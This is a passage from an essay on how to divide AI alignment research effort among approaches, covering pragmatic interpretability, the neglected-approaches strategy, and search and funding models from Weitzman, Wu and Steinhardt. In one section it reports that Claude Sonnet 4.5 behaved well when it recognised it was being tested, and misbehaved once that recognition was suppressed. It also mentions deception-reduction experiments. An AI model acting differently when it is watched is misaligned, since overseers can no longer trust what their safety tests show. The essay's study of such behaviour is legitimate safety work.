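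Another commenter argued that Alice may be the one making the mistake. The best-known objections to ELK and debate concern the worst case, and nobody has proved that either must fail in practice. The commenter compared this with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through many cities. It is very hard in general, but restricted versions can have fast solutions. The commenter also cited a training method that made language models more resistant to persistent harmful behaviour, and experiments in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. People who had accepted the theoretical objections would never have run these experiments. The commenter hoped that a combination of imperfect methods would be enough to align an early system, which could then help align the next one.

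These results show that exploratory work can make progress on present systems, but not that the progress will carry over to much stronger ones, which Soares and Wentworth doubt. Even a defender of the streetlight argument made an exception for interpretability, after a commenter compared it with the early language model GPT-2. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards AGI or just a novelty.

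The joke assumes that the man knows he lost his keys in the park. If he is unsure, good light is a reason to start searching there, but a poor reason to stay. Suppose he thinks there is only a 10% chance that the keys are under the light, but he can search there 20 times as fast as in the park. Suppose also that an hour in the park would give him a 63% chance of finding keys that were there. Under the search rule from the previous section, he should begin under the light, stay for about two and a half minutes, and then spend 57 minutes of every hour in the park.

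A man who has searched a patch of pavement knows that his keys are not there, but Bob can publish on debate for years without learning whether it will ever matter, so it is harder for him to tell when to move on. Wentworth's remedy is easier to check than his diagnosis. If funders supported physicists on the core problems for several years and they produced nothing that outsiders recognised as progress, that would count against his view.

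### The pragmatic turn in interpretability

By contrast, some researchers believe that many approaches can each reduce the risk somewhat, so usefulness is a matter of degree. In a 2025 interview, Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of his field was probably dead. That December, his team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

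The team gave up its hope of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It had judged these tools by how accurately they reconstructed a network's internal activity, and newer designs were more accurate. But some error always remained, and nobody could say how much was acceptable or what a smaller error meant. The team learned more from a practical test. It had predicted that a classifier built on sparse autoencoders would cope better with unfamiliar data, but on the whole the classifier did not.

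The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, a test on today's models that stands in for that problem in future ones. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a pattern in its internal activity that accompanied this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. From this, Nanda (2025) concluded in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should try simple methods first.

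Both camps can cite this example. A more capable model defeated a safety test, as Soares would expect, but people with a very incomplete understanding of the model then partly repaired the test. The result isn't completely certain, because subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, although the Google DeepMind team doesn't think it did.

If usefulness is a matter of degree, ordinary work looks much better than a long shot. Suppose ten safeguards each have a 50% chance of removing a tenth of whatever risk remains. Each removes 5% of the remaining risk on average, and together they remove about 40% of the total. A long shot with a 2% chance of removing all the risk removes 2% on average, so another safeguard is the better choice however many are already in place.

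But suppose half of the original risk comes from systems on which no such safeguard works. The same ten safeguards then remove only 20% of the total. An eleventh would remove another 1.5%, and the long shot 1.6%. Much of the dispute between Wentworth and the pragmatists is about how much of the risk such safeguards cannot reduce.

The team members conceded that the most important discoveries might come from undirected curiosity, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to support. They want some of the field to work that way but expect that too many people already do, since researchers enjoy it. When asked whether they were just giving up, they answered "Maybe?" and said they had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well.

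A proxy can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector which only catches a model admitting to itself that it should lie would score perfectly and miss real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who try to improve both their understanding and a practical score will end up prioritizing the score. Its example is a tool that puts a network's internal activity into words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to the description, and the tool may invent thoughts that the network never had. The pragmatic view would be hard to defend if fixes kept working on one generation of models and failing on the next.

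### Whether such work has an expected effect of zero

Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the comments on Google DeepMind's essay that asking how a project will have an impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. He also wrote that large parts of the field were no longer even trying to solve alignment, and it seemed to him that everyone had given up.

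Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe they can reduce the risk a lot without understanding intelligence from first principles. He argued that most progress in the world happens that way, and that several current methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe. Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought modest approaches could greatly reduce the risk.

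When pressed, Ngo distinguished three kinds of work: work meant mainly to persuade politicians, work that tries to align models by engineering, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science. Only interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are) seemed robustly good to him. He could not tell whether most other work, including training on human feedback and almost all governance work, had a good, bad or roughly zero effect on average.

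Shah took this to mean that people should treat the expected benefit of engineering work as zero. He agreed that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he thought the work as a whole reduced the risk substantially. Work with a 10% chance of doing harm can still have a large expected benefit, so part of the disagreement was about what it means for work to help "reliably".

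The rest was about the shape of the problem. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, which Shah found hard to square with Ngo's low opinion of engineering. If the chance of success rises gradually as people make progress, and they are partway there, many different things should help. For example, work that raises the odds of success by a tenth would raise a 70% chance by about 2 percentage points. But if there is a 70% chance that success is 99% likely and a 30% chance that it is only 1% likely, the overall chance is still about 70%, and raising the odds by a tenth in either case adds less than 0.1 points. Shah described this kind of split as one way to reconcile Ngo's beliefs, though he thought few people held such a view.

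So a moderate chance of catastrophe does not by itself show that modest work is valuable. Neither man offered evidence about which shape is right, and Ngo worried as much about harm as about wasted effort. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

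### Approaches that hardly anyone has tried

AE Studio, which ran the survey of alignment researchers mentioned earlier, thinks the best directions are probably unexplored. Its researchers say that talent and money are concentrated on a few popular approaches, while the space of plausible ones is vast. They therefore try many ideas, each with only a small chance of being the one that matters, and use engineers to test quickly which ones work. This implies something like the even field described in the previous section, except that nobody is working on most of the approaches yet. This view favors starting something new, or at least testing it.

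Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that this small programme has 15 full-time researchers, and it lists three papers on very different subjects. One is about whether language models report subjective experience. Another, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), tries to reduce deception by training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways internally. The researchers gave three models this extra training five times each, which took about 65 minutes in total, and tested every trained version on 250 examples of a scenario designed to elicit deception. Such a test cannot settle much about a capable agent, but an approach whose first experiment needs so little training doesn't need a high chance of success to be worth trying.

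The company's most prominent result came in July 2026, when Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues worked with researchers at Anthropic on a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for instance so that only trusted users have access to it. A developer could do this by training a separate model for each set of permissions and leaving out the relevant data each time, but that would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* instead adds small modules to each layer of a single network. Labels on the training data determine which parts of the network learn from it, so that each module collects one category of sensitive knowledge and the developer can later switch that module off.

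In experiments, one such model approximated five separately trained ones, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. AE Studio lists the paper as a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. AE Studio has also publicised a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the research potentially promising for making openly released models safer, but Anthropic staff helped to write the paper. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

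This is a good return for a small group, but weak evidence that the solution to alignment lies in an unexplored area. The method guards against people misusing a model. A system with bad aims could still have them after losing its knowledge of biological weapons.

Neglect can be a sign that an approach is weak, but how strong a sign depends on why people stayed away. Suppose 10% of approaches are good, and researchers who look into them drop 80% of the weak ones and 40% of the good ones. A dropped approach then has about a 5% chance of being good. If nobody has looked into an approach, its neglect is no evidence and the chance remains 10%. If Wentworth is right that people abandon good approaches more often than weak ones because the good ones are harder, then abandonment makes an approach more likely to be good. With the two drop rates reversed, an abandoned approach has an 18% chance of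 being good. It is therefore useful to know whether others tried a neglected approach and why they stopped.

AE Studio also uses an unusual criterion, looking for methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Developers who keep improving their systems would then keep the safety method instead of removing it, which would make adoption much more likely. But such a method may also speed up AI development, which is the harm Ngo describes.

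The view is also hard to refute, because even a long run of failures is weak evidence against it when each approach had only a small chance of success. If the neglected ideas repeatedly failed for reasons that experts had named in advance, that would be stronger and earlier evidence that the field was right to neglect them.

### Spreading effort over levels of difficulty

All these disagreements are partly about how hard alignment is. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, once drew a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, to impossible. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most competent approaches will contribute something if alignment is like making steam engines safe, but if it is like P versus NP, almost all of them will fail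 and success will depend on an idea that funding alone cannot produce.

In early 2026 an essay posted online tried to place alignment on this scale by comparing the amount of work each problem had taken.

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, from its beginnings to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, in its first 55 years | 3,000–6,000 |
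| AI safety, in its first 25 years | 3,600–27,000 |

The essayist took 10,000 person-years as a middle estimate of the work done on AI safety so far and asked how far the other fields had got after that much work. Steam safety reached that point in the 1880s, when its work was nearly finished, and few researchers would say the same of AI safety. Rocketry reached it around 1950, when most informed people thought a moon landing was decades or generations away, and the essayist felt that AI safety was further along than that. So AI safety is probably between the two, with perhaps 10 to 20% of the work done, which implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. The essayist did not expect the field to finish in time, and called for it to grow much faster and, if possible, to gain more time.

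These figures are rough because chatbots produced most of them, and their estimates for AI safety differed widely. Using the full range in the table, the total could be from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The comparison also assumes that safety comes from adding layers of precautions, as in aviation. The essayist doubted that superintelligent systems would need something completely different, but Soares believes they would. If he is right, much of the past work may not count, and person-years are the wrong measure.

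Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so some people think the field should prepare for several levels of difficulty at once. One proposal is to divide researchers in proportion to the probability of each level. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easy and a 5% chance that it solves itself, then 75% of the work should go to methods for the hard case. Under this proposal, the split is a rule of thumb for researchers to weigh alongside deadlines and personal fit.

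Covering several levels is sound, but the proportions are wrong. If the problem solves itself, nobody needs to work on it. Staffing for the other levels should depend on how much another person would add. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of solving the easy version and a 0.1% chance of solving the hard one. A field of 100 people should then put about 47 on the hard version, and a field of 1,000 should put about 930 on it. The hard version's share is below 75% in a small field because the easy version offers quicker gains, but it rises above 75% in a large field as useful work on the easy version runs out.

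This picture would be wrong if approaches could not be ranked on a single scale. For example, a method might work on a very capable system with one design but fail on a less capable system with a different design. The field would then need to cover different kinds of AI as well as different levels of difficulty.

### Whether the best direction is a thousand times better

A participant in an online discussion of alignment research made the most extreme case for choosing carefully, arguing that one unit of progress in the best direction is worth more than a thousand in a random useful one. Another participant agreed, but added that work can also help by convincing people that there is a problem or by building the field. These benefits are also greater if the work addresses the right problem.

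If the claim is true, trying to work on the best direction can be worthwhile even for a researcher who will probably misidentify it. Suppose a wrong guess achieves nothing, and progress in the best direction is 100 times slower than elsewhere. The attempt is still worthwhile if the researcher has more than a 10% chance of having identified that direction. If progress there is only 10 times slower, the chance only needs to be above 1%. If it is 1,000 times slower, there is no advantage even for a researcher who is certain.

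But nobody has measured the factor of a thousand, and it is limited because no approach can remove more than all of the risk. If completing an ordinary direction would remove 1% of the risk, the factor can be at most 100, assuming that both directions take the same number of units of progress to complete. The claim therefore fits Wentworth's picture of the field much better than Nanda's, and is not independent evidence for either.

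The people who care most about direction also disagree about which one is best. Soares doubts Wentworth's approach, Ngo favours agent foundations and interpretability, and AE Studio looks where hardly anyone has worked. If five people each name a different direction as the best, at most one of them is right, so their average chance of being right is at most 20%. With progress 100 times slower, a 20% chance would still justify the gamble if the factor were 1,000, but not if it were 100. Even when the gamble is worthwhile, it is a reason for five people to work on five different directions rather than all join whoever sounds most certain.

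## When to try, drop or return to an approach

Five people who each pursue a different direction don't have to commit to it for life. The first weeks of work on an approach often show whether it deserves more time, so someone who will act on that evidence can reasonably try approaches that would be a poor choice for a career.

### What a month can buy

Suppose a long shot has a 2% chance of being sound and would take four years to complete. Count its value in years of the best other work that the same researcher could do, and suppose that success would be worth 100 of those years. Committing to the whole project is then worth

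0.02 × 100 − 4 = −2

so the researcher loses two years on average. The probability would have to be 4% to break even.

Now suppose that the researcher can spend the first month on a test that 90% of sound approaches pass and only 10% of unsound ones. The approach passes 11.6% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that it is sound from 2% to 15.5%, which easily justifies the remaining 47 months. If it fails, the researcher quits. The plan is worth

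0.018 × 100 − 0.116 × 3.92 − 0.08 ≈ +1.3

The first term is the chance that the approach is sound and passes the test, multiplied by the prize. The second is the chance of continuing after the test, multiplied by the time the remaining work would take. The third is the month spent on the test. The option to quit lowers the break-even probability from 4% to about 0.55%. The researcher will still probably waste the month, because the approach fails the test 88% of the time.

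The value of information is the gain from learning something that improves later choices. It is zero if the result would not change what the researcher does. If half of all unsound approaches passed the test, a pass would raise the 2% only to 3.5%, still too low to justify going on, so there would be no reason to run the test. In this example, the test is worth the month only if it exposes at least 57% of unsound approaches.

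The gain also depends on the researcher quitting when a test fails. If they carry on after half of all failed tests, the gain of 1.3 years becomes a loss of about 0.4, which is worse than never starting. Turner's years of work on impact measures suggest this is a real danger.

A harder problem in AI safety is testing whether a solution would reduce the risk, because experiments mostly test whether a problem can be solved. In the first example of this kind, the problem had a one in five chance of being solved, and a solution had a one in ten chance of reducing the risk. A perfect one-month test of whether the problem can be solved would make the approach worth trying, at +1.1 years. A perfect test of whether a solution would reduce the risk would be worth more, at +1.5 years, because it would stop more bad projects. The Atari games that Krakovna proposed could have exposed an impact measure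 that didn't work, but not one that worked and was irrelevant to the risk.

### Which option to open first

A researcher with several untried options also has to choose the order in which to try them. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each holds a prize, and she knows only the probabilities of its possible sizes. She pays to open a box, may have to wait for the result, and can stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

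Weitzman proved that she needs just one number for each box, which he called its reservation price. Imagine that she already holds a certain prize z. If z is small, she should pay to open the box, because it may contain something better. If z is large, she should not bother. The box's reserve value is the z at which she is indifferent. When there is no delay, it is the solution to

cost of opening = the average amount by which the contents exceed z

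where contents below z count as exceeding it by nothing. She should open the box with the highest reserve value first, and stop once her best prize is larger than the reserve value of every closed box. The calculation for one box does not depend on what is in the others.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies for making the same product and would use only the better one. The company discounts future money at 10% per period.

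| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (20% chance) or nothing (80%) |
| Value if the company tries only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reserve value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The reserve values come from setting z equal to the value of opening the box with z to fall back on:

alpha: z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z) / 1.1, so z = 55.8

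omega: z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z) / 1.21, so z = 58.0

The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and has a much higher average payoff. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha, which is still available if omega fails. If the company starts with alpha and gets only 55, it will want to try omega anyway. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, describes a more extreme case, in which a searcher who opened the better-looking box first would open the other one whatever the first contained. The first result would therefore not help the searcher in deciding what to do next.

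The size of payoffs below the reserve value does not affect the order in which Pandora opens the boxes. A box that contains either 240 or nothing has the same priority as one that contains either 240 or 50, because Pandora would keep searching after finding either nothing or 50. Weitzman concluded that people should consider low-probability, high-payoff options early, even though such options are less likely to supply the prize Pandora finally keeps.

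The gain from the right order can be small, however. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 to the company, and starting with alpha 55.9. For a box that contains either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, and costs c to open, the reserve value without delay is

z = R − c/p

Suppose an ordinary approach has a 50% chance of a prize of 20, a long shot has a 3% chance of a prize of 200, and each costs 2 to try. Their reserve values are 16 and 133, so the long shot should come first. But trying it first is worth 11.76 on average, barely more than the 11.70 from trying it second, because the long shot rarely makes the ordinary approach unnecessary. The decision to stop matters more. If the researcher tries the ordinary approach first, and the long shot only if that fails, the average falls to 10.

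The long shot ranks high in this example only because its prize is larger. If every approach would do the same good, so that R is equal for all of them, Pandora should open the box with the highest probability of success per month of work. She would try a 2% approach that she could settle in a month before a 30% approach that would take two years, because the second averages only 1.25% per month.

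Weitzman's formula can also account for harm. In a footnote, he suggests including a chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which ends the search and destroys every prize. A 1% chance of such an accident lowers the long shot's reserve value from 133 to 99, but lowers the ordinary approach's only from 16 to 15.6. The long shot's value falls more because it depends on keeping the chance of a rare success, which an accident would remove.

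Weitzman listed the model's unrealistic assumptions. Pandora learns nothing about one box from opening another, cannot abandon a box halfway, opens only one at a time and has no deadline. The most important assumption for research is that opening a box shows her exactly what it contains, but a researcher who has worked on an approach for a year without success may still not know whether there was anything to find.

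### When failure has two explanations

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (November 2026 version) is about this kind of uncertainty. As in the earlier break-even model, only sound approaches can succeed and one success is enough. But in Wu's model, a researcher starts with no approaches and can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new one, which is as likely to be sound as any other. The researcher has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the approaches found so far. A breakthrough is worth more the sooner it comes.

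Sound approaches succeed faster on easy problems than on hard ones. A year without success may therefore mean that the approach is unsound, which is a reason to switch, or that the problem is hard, which is a reason to be patient.

If the researcher already knows how hard the problem is, only the first explanation remains uncertain. The best plan is then to give each approach the same amount of effort and drop it for good if it hasn't worked. This is because work on a second approach doesn't change the case for the first, and a fresh approach always looks as good as the first one did at the start. The researcher should spend longer on each approach if new ones are hard to find, and less time if sound approaches usually succeed quickly.

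When the difficulty is unknown, failure on one approach is evidence about all the others. In one of Wu's examples, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 75% chance of being sound. If the unit of time is a year, a sound approach takes six months on average when the problem is easy and a year when it is hard. Starting a new approach reduces the payoff by a tenth of the value of an immediate success. The best plan is to spend just under 13 months on the first approach and then the same time on a second. The table shows what the researcher should believe if nothing works.

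| | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that the first approach is sound |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 75% |
| After 13 months on the first approach | 60% | 41% |
| After 13 more months on the second | 69% | 43% |

If a second approach also fails, that suggests the problem is hard, which would explain why the first approach had produced nothing. The first approach is then slightly more likely to be sound than it seemed when the researcher left it, even though nobody has worked on it since. The researcher should return to it, divide six or seven weeks between the two approaches, and only then look for a third.

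The first approach is now more likely to be sound, but sound approaches now seem slower. Wu notes that the second effect is always larger, so the first approach has not become a quicker route to success. The researcher returns to it because the appeal of a brand-new approach has fallen even further. This pattern repeats until something works. The researcher works on each new approach until it catches up with the old ones, then works on all of them together, and each round takes more effort per approach before it is time to look for another.

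A researcher who follows this plan also never stops looking for new approaches, provided that a hard problem is still solvable, even if they would not have started on a problem they knew was hard. After enough failure on a set of approaches, most likely all of them are unsound. Effort on an unsound approach gives no evidence about the problem's difficulty, so the researcher's estimate of the difficulty moves back toward the initial estimate, at which a new approach was worth trying. If "hard" means impossible, the researcher eventually stops looking.

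In the basic model, all new approaches look equally good. If some look better, the researcher should start with the most promising and then keep the chance of a breakthrough per unit of effort equal across the approaches in use. Koopman's submarine hunters divided their effort in much the same way. Returning to an old approach can then make sense even when the difficulty is known, because the remaining untried approaches are less promising.

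### Why a funded researcher searches too narrowly

Wu also considers an investor who funds an entrepreneur and promises them a share of the value of success, but cannot see which approaches the entrepreneur is working on. Both want a solution as soon as possible. But the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of starting each new approach and receives only part of the benefit, and so stays too long on the approaches already started.

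The effect can be large. Take a smoothed version of the model, with the costs and probabilities from the example above and a problem known to be hard. Someone who kept the full value of success would spend about 9 months on each approach. Someone who kept half would spend about 14 months, and someone who kept a quarter would spend about 24.

A safety researcher on a grant is in a similar position. To switch approaches, the researcher has to learn a new subject, find new collaborators and admit that the old project failed, while almost all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people. Wu's result gives a funder a reason to pay for the switch itself, for example with a few months of salary for retraining.

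If the difficulty is known, the investor does best to offer a larger share for an early success than for a later one, which encourages the entrepreneur to open several approaches at the start. If the difficulty is uncertain, the entrepreneur loses hope as failures accumulate and becomes less willing to look for new approaches, so the investor may need to raise the share over time instead. Wu finds that the best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure.

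### How much of this carries over to AI safety

Several of Wu's assumptions fit AI safety well. Researchers don't know which approaches are sound or how hard alignment is, starting something new takes real effort, and they have more ideas than time. One of Wu's examples is a computer scientist trying to build artificial general intelligence without knowing which design would work or how large the system would have to be.

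The model assumes a single success that researchers would recognise, which fits AI safety badly. Under that assumption, the absence of a breakthrough is evidence against an approach. But an alignment method that works in the laboratory may still fail on a much stronger system, and the people who developed it may not find out in time. Years of encouraging papers, or years without any, are therefore only weak evidence about whether an approach is sound. The assumption fits even worse if Nanda is right that safety will come from many partial safeguards, since no single result would end the search.

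The model also has no deadline. The researcher prefers an early success but always has time for another attempt. With a deadline, the best plan would depend on how much time was left. Finally, the model leaves out the by-products of failed approaches.

The argument for returning to old approaches holds even without the full model, as long as researchers can recognise failure and a common difficulty could explain why several approaches failed. Both seem true of at least some safety research. When every approach in a field has disappointed, researchers should therefore be slower to conclude that the early ones were bad ideas.

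### Looking for the fastest way to fail

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives advice on how to order tasks within a single project. He had made little progress for over a year. After changing his method, he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

Many people begin with the easiest part of a project. Steinhardt used to do the same, and would then reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and have to throw the whole plan away. Starting with the hardest part is not quite right either, because a task can be hard just because it takes long. He recommends doing first whatever resolves the most uncertainty per unit of time. If a task has a chance p of succeeding and takes time T, and failure could show itself at any moment, the rate at which failures appear is

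rate = ln(1/p) / T

and the tasks with the highest rates should come first. In one of his examples, an easy task takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The rates are 0.21 and 0.23 per hour, so the hard task should come first, by a narrow margin. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the order is reversed. Doing the easy task first then saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for doing the hard one first.

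Weitzman's rule applies to alternatives, where one good prize is enough, so when the prizes are equal Pandora starts with the boxes where success is likely and takes little effort to find. Steinhardt's rule applies to projects whose parts must all work, so he starts with the parts that are likely to fail and whose failure takes little effort to detect. A safety researcher needs Weitzman's rule to choose between approaches and Steinhardt's to examine the chosen one.

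The five factors in the earlier estimate for debate, each given a 50% chance, show how the second rule would work. Suppose it would take two years to learn whether the problem can be solved, and two weeks of reading and argument to learn whether a solution would matter. Investigating the second question would then expose failures about 50 times as fast, so it should come first. Two weeks will seldom settle such a question completely, but Turner took only five minutes to list doubts about impact measures.

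A researcher can often get much of the information from a task without finishing it. Before preparing a huge dataset, Steinhardt would download a few thousand examples and look at some of them by hand. If a system needs three components and one is hard to build, he might first use a fake version with an unfair advantage, for example access to the right answers. If the system fails even with that advantage, he doesn't need to build the real component. This test doesn't help when the main doubt is about the hard component itself.

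Before he rules out an idea because an experiment failed, he asks why it failed and whether the same cause would defeat other versions of the idea, since one experiment may have tested only a thousandth of them. He once spent months on different methods before realising that they had all failed for the same reason, which he could have seen within a couple of weeks. He doesn't think feeling discouraged is enough evidence to rule out an approach, but he considers it a good reason to try to prove that the approach cannot work. If he tries and fails to prove it, he often becomes more hopeful.

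Steinhardt wants to reject bad ideas quickly so that he has time to try ideas that will probably fail, and he does not intend his advice as a case for safe projects. The main evidence for the method is his own experience, and his examples come from machine learning and mathematics, where a counterexample or a simulation can settle a question. He also admits that he made up all the probabilities in his examples and that he sorts real tasks only into rough groups.

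### Whether beginners should search widely

A participant in an online discussion of AI safety argued that a young field should survey many directions before investing heavily in any of them, as a company should talk to customers before building its product. They added that this works best for people who can judge well which directions are promising. Experienced programmers, for example, benefit from considering several solutions to a puzzle before developing one, but someone with less than a year of practice may do better to pick one almost at random and follow it through, because only that experience will teach them what to look for.

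The one-month test was worthwhile only if it exposed at least 57% of unsound approaches. An expert might manage that, but a beginner who can spot only half of them would gain nothing from the test itself. After surveying twenty approaches, they would be left with about ten dead ends that still looked promising. Working on one approach for a year could teach them to recognise other unsound ones, but they would learn slowly if it gave them little feedback.

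The participant thought that AI safety had historically been too narrow, with much early effort going into decision theory, and that people were too confident in their intuitions because so few had worked through the details of unusual proposals. One suggested remedy was a tournament in which one player would propose an approach, another would try to break it and a judge would decide. The strongest proposals and objections would go on to the next round. This would let beginners rely on other people's judgement, but only if the judges had good judgement themselves.

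In established science, exploration seems worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?* studies laboratories that work out the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. In its simulations, their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. But these laboratories ran hundreds of thousands of projects in which a team either found the structure or did not, so they could improve their judgement in a way that safety researchers mostly cannot.

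### Evidence on tolerating early failure

Researchers will try long shots only if they can survive the likely failure. American medical research seems to punish such failure. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) measured the risk of National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from earlier work. By every measure, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators.

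*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that more patience would help. It studies the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that chooses scientists rather than projects and tolerates early failure. The institute's first review is lenient, it renews more than 80% of appointments, and it gives scientists it drops two more years of funding. The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists describe in advance, and is less forgiving at renewal.

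The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the institute's choices. By their preferred estimate, an appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited.

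The appointed scientists also failed more often. They published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their papers from before the appointment. If the funder had merely picked better scientists, we would not expect them to have more failures as well. Their work also used newer keywords and drew citations from a wider range of journals, which fits the idea that they were exploring.

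The institute's support may not have caused all of this, according to a detailed critique on the science blog Nintil. Before their appointments, the institute's scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many, so the ratio rose by only about 16% before any adjustment. The 96% figure comes from a method that is more easily skewed by trends that began before the appointment, and a simpler comparison in the same study gives 43%.

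The institute also interviewed its candidates, so it could learn things about them that publication records don't show. The study's model of whom the institute would choose explained only 16% of the variation, so the adjustment may have missed much of what made the chosen scientists different. An appointment brought money and prestige as well as the institute's patience, and the study cannot fully separate their effects. The study reasonably supports the view that secure funding helps outstanding scientists explore, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the effect on an average researcher is even less certain.

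The NIH's Pioneer award gives scientists up to five years of generous funding based on their record and a broad outline. Nintil describes an evaluation in which experts rated the best papers of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 well above those of comparable scientists on ordinary grants. But the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers, and usually more citations in total. Whether the award was a good use of money depends on how much more valuable a rare outstanding result is than several ordinary ones.

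More time alone may do little to make researchers take risks. When a survey asked professors how they would use hypothetical grants of different lengths, longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks, and only slightly. Professors without tenure still had to produce results before their tenure decisions.

This evidence seems to conflict with the advice to quit early. The blog Nintil cites a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending those that show no early promise. Nintil objects that researchers choose what to propose. If they expect a funder to end slow projects, they won't propose ideas that need more time.

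A funder can avoid much of the conflict by supporting a researcher for several years and letting them drop approaches quickly. A researcher whose salary depends on one project has a strong reason to keep it going, while one with several years of secure funding can drop it after a month. Some Pioneer winners used this freedom. Of 21 interviewed, 7 said they had changed what they were working on, and 6 thought their original project had failed.

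If a funder cannot offer several years of funding, small grants may serve some of the same purpose. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme pays €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of high-risk work. Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* reports an evaluation in which researchers whose original idea failed often still published new methods or unexpected findings. That makes failure less damaging to a career, though it may also mean that the projects were not very risky.

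## How one researcher's choice relates to the whole field's allocation

Even when a grant covers the risk, someone has to decide how many people should work on each long shot, and which people. Suppose a field of 100 people would do best with exactly one person on a certain long shot. All 100 could agree that someone should work on it without any of them having a reason to be that person. If each leaves it to the others, nobody does it, and if everyone who notices the gap moves to fill it, the long shot soon has too many people. Choosing at random doesn't help much. If each person independently has a 1% chance of joining, there is a 37% chance that nobody joins and a 26% chance that two or more do.

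A researcher who thinks someone should pursue an approach still needs to know who else is working on it or about to start, and whether they themselves are better suited to it than the others who might take it on. The break-even probability depends on the same information.

People often confuse claims about what is most valuable at the margin with claims about what the whole field should do. In one online argument, a researcher complained that when he said alignment was not the most valuable thing to work on at the margin, alignment researchers thought he was telling people not to work on it. One of them replied that the two statements were pretty similar. He wouldn't have minded much if the advice had been aimed at established alignment researchers, but he objected to a researcher giving it to students. Students are still deciding what to work on, and if they all follow the same advice, they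 change which work is most valuable at the margin.

### Why a community should not all back the better method

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the standard argument for dividing researchers between approaches in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). His example is the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, which almost every chemist in Europe believed in the 1770s and which had been abandoned by 1804. Kitcher imagines that at noon on one day in 1787, an experiment shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have worked on phlogiston that morning and all on its rival soon afterwards. Anyone in charge of the chemists would have wanted some working on each theory.

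In his main model, chemists want to know a molecule's structure. They can use X-ray crystallography or build toy models and guess. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone uses it, and if it is the wrong method, they never find the answer.

Kitcher gives each method the same kind of curve as the break-even model, so that n people succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the two methods cannot both work. If there are N chemists, the best number to put on crystallography is

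n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / (2k)

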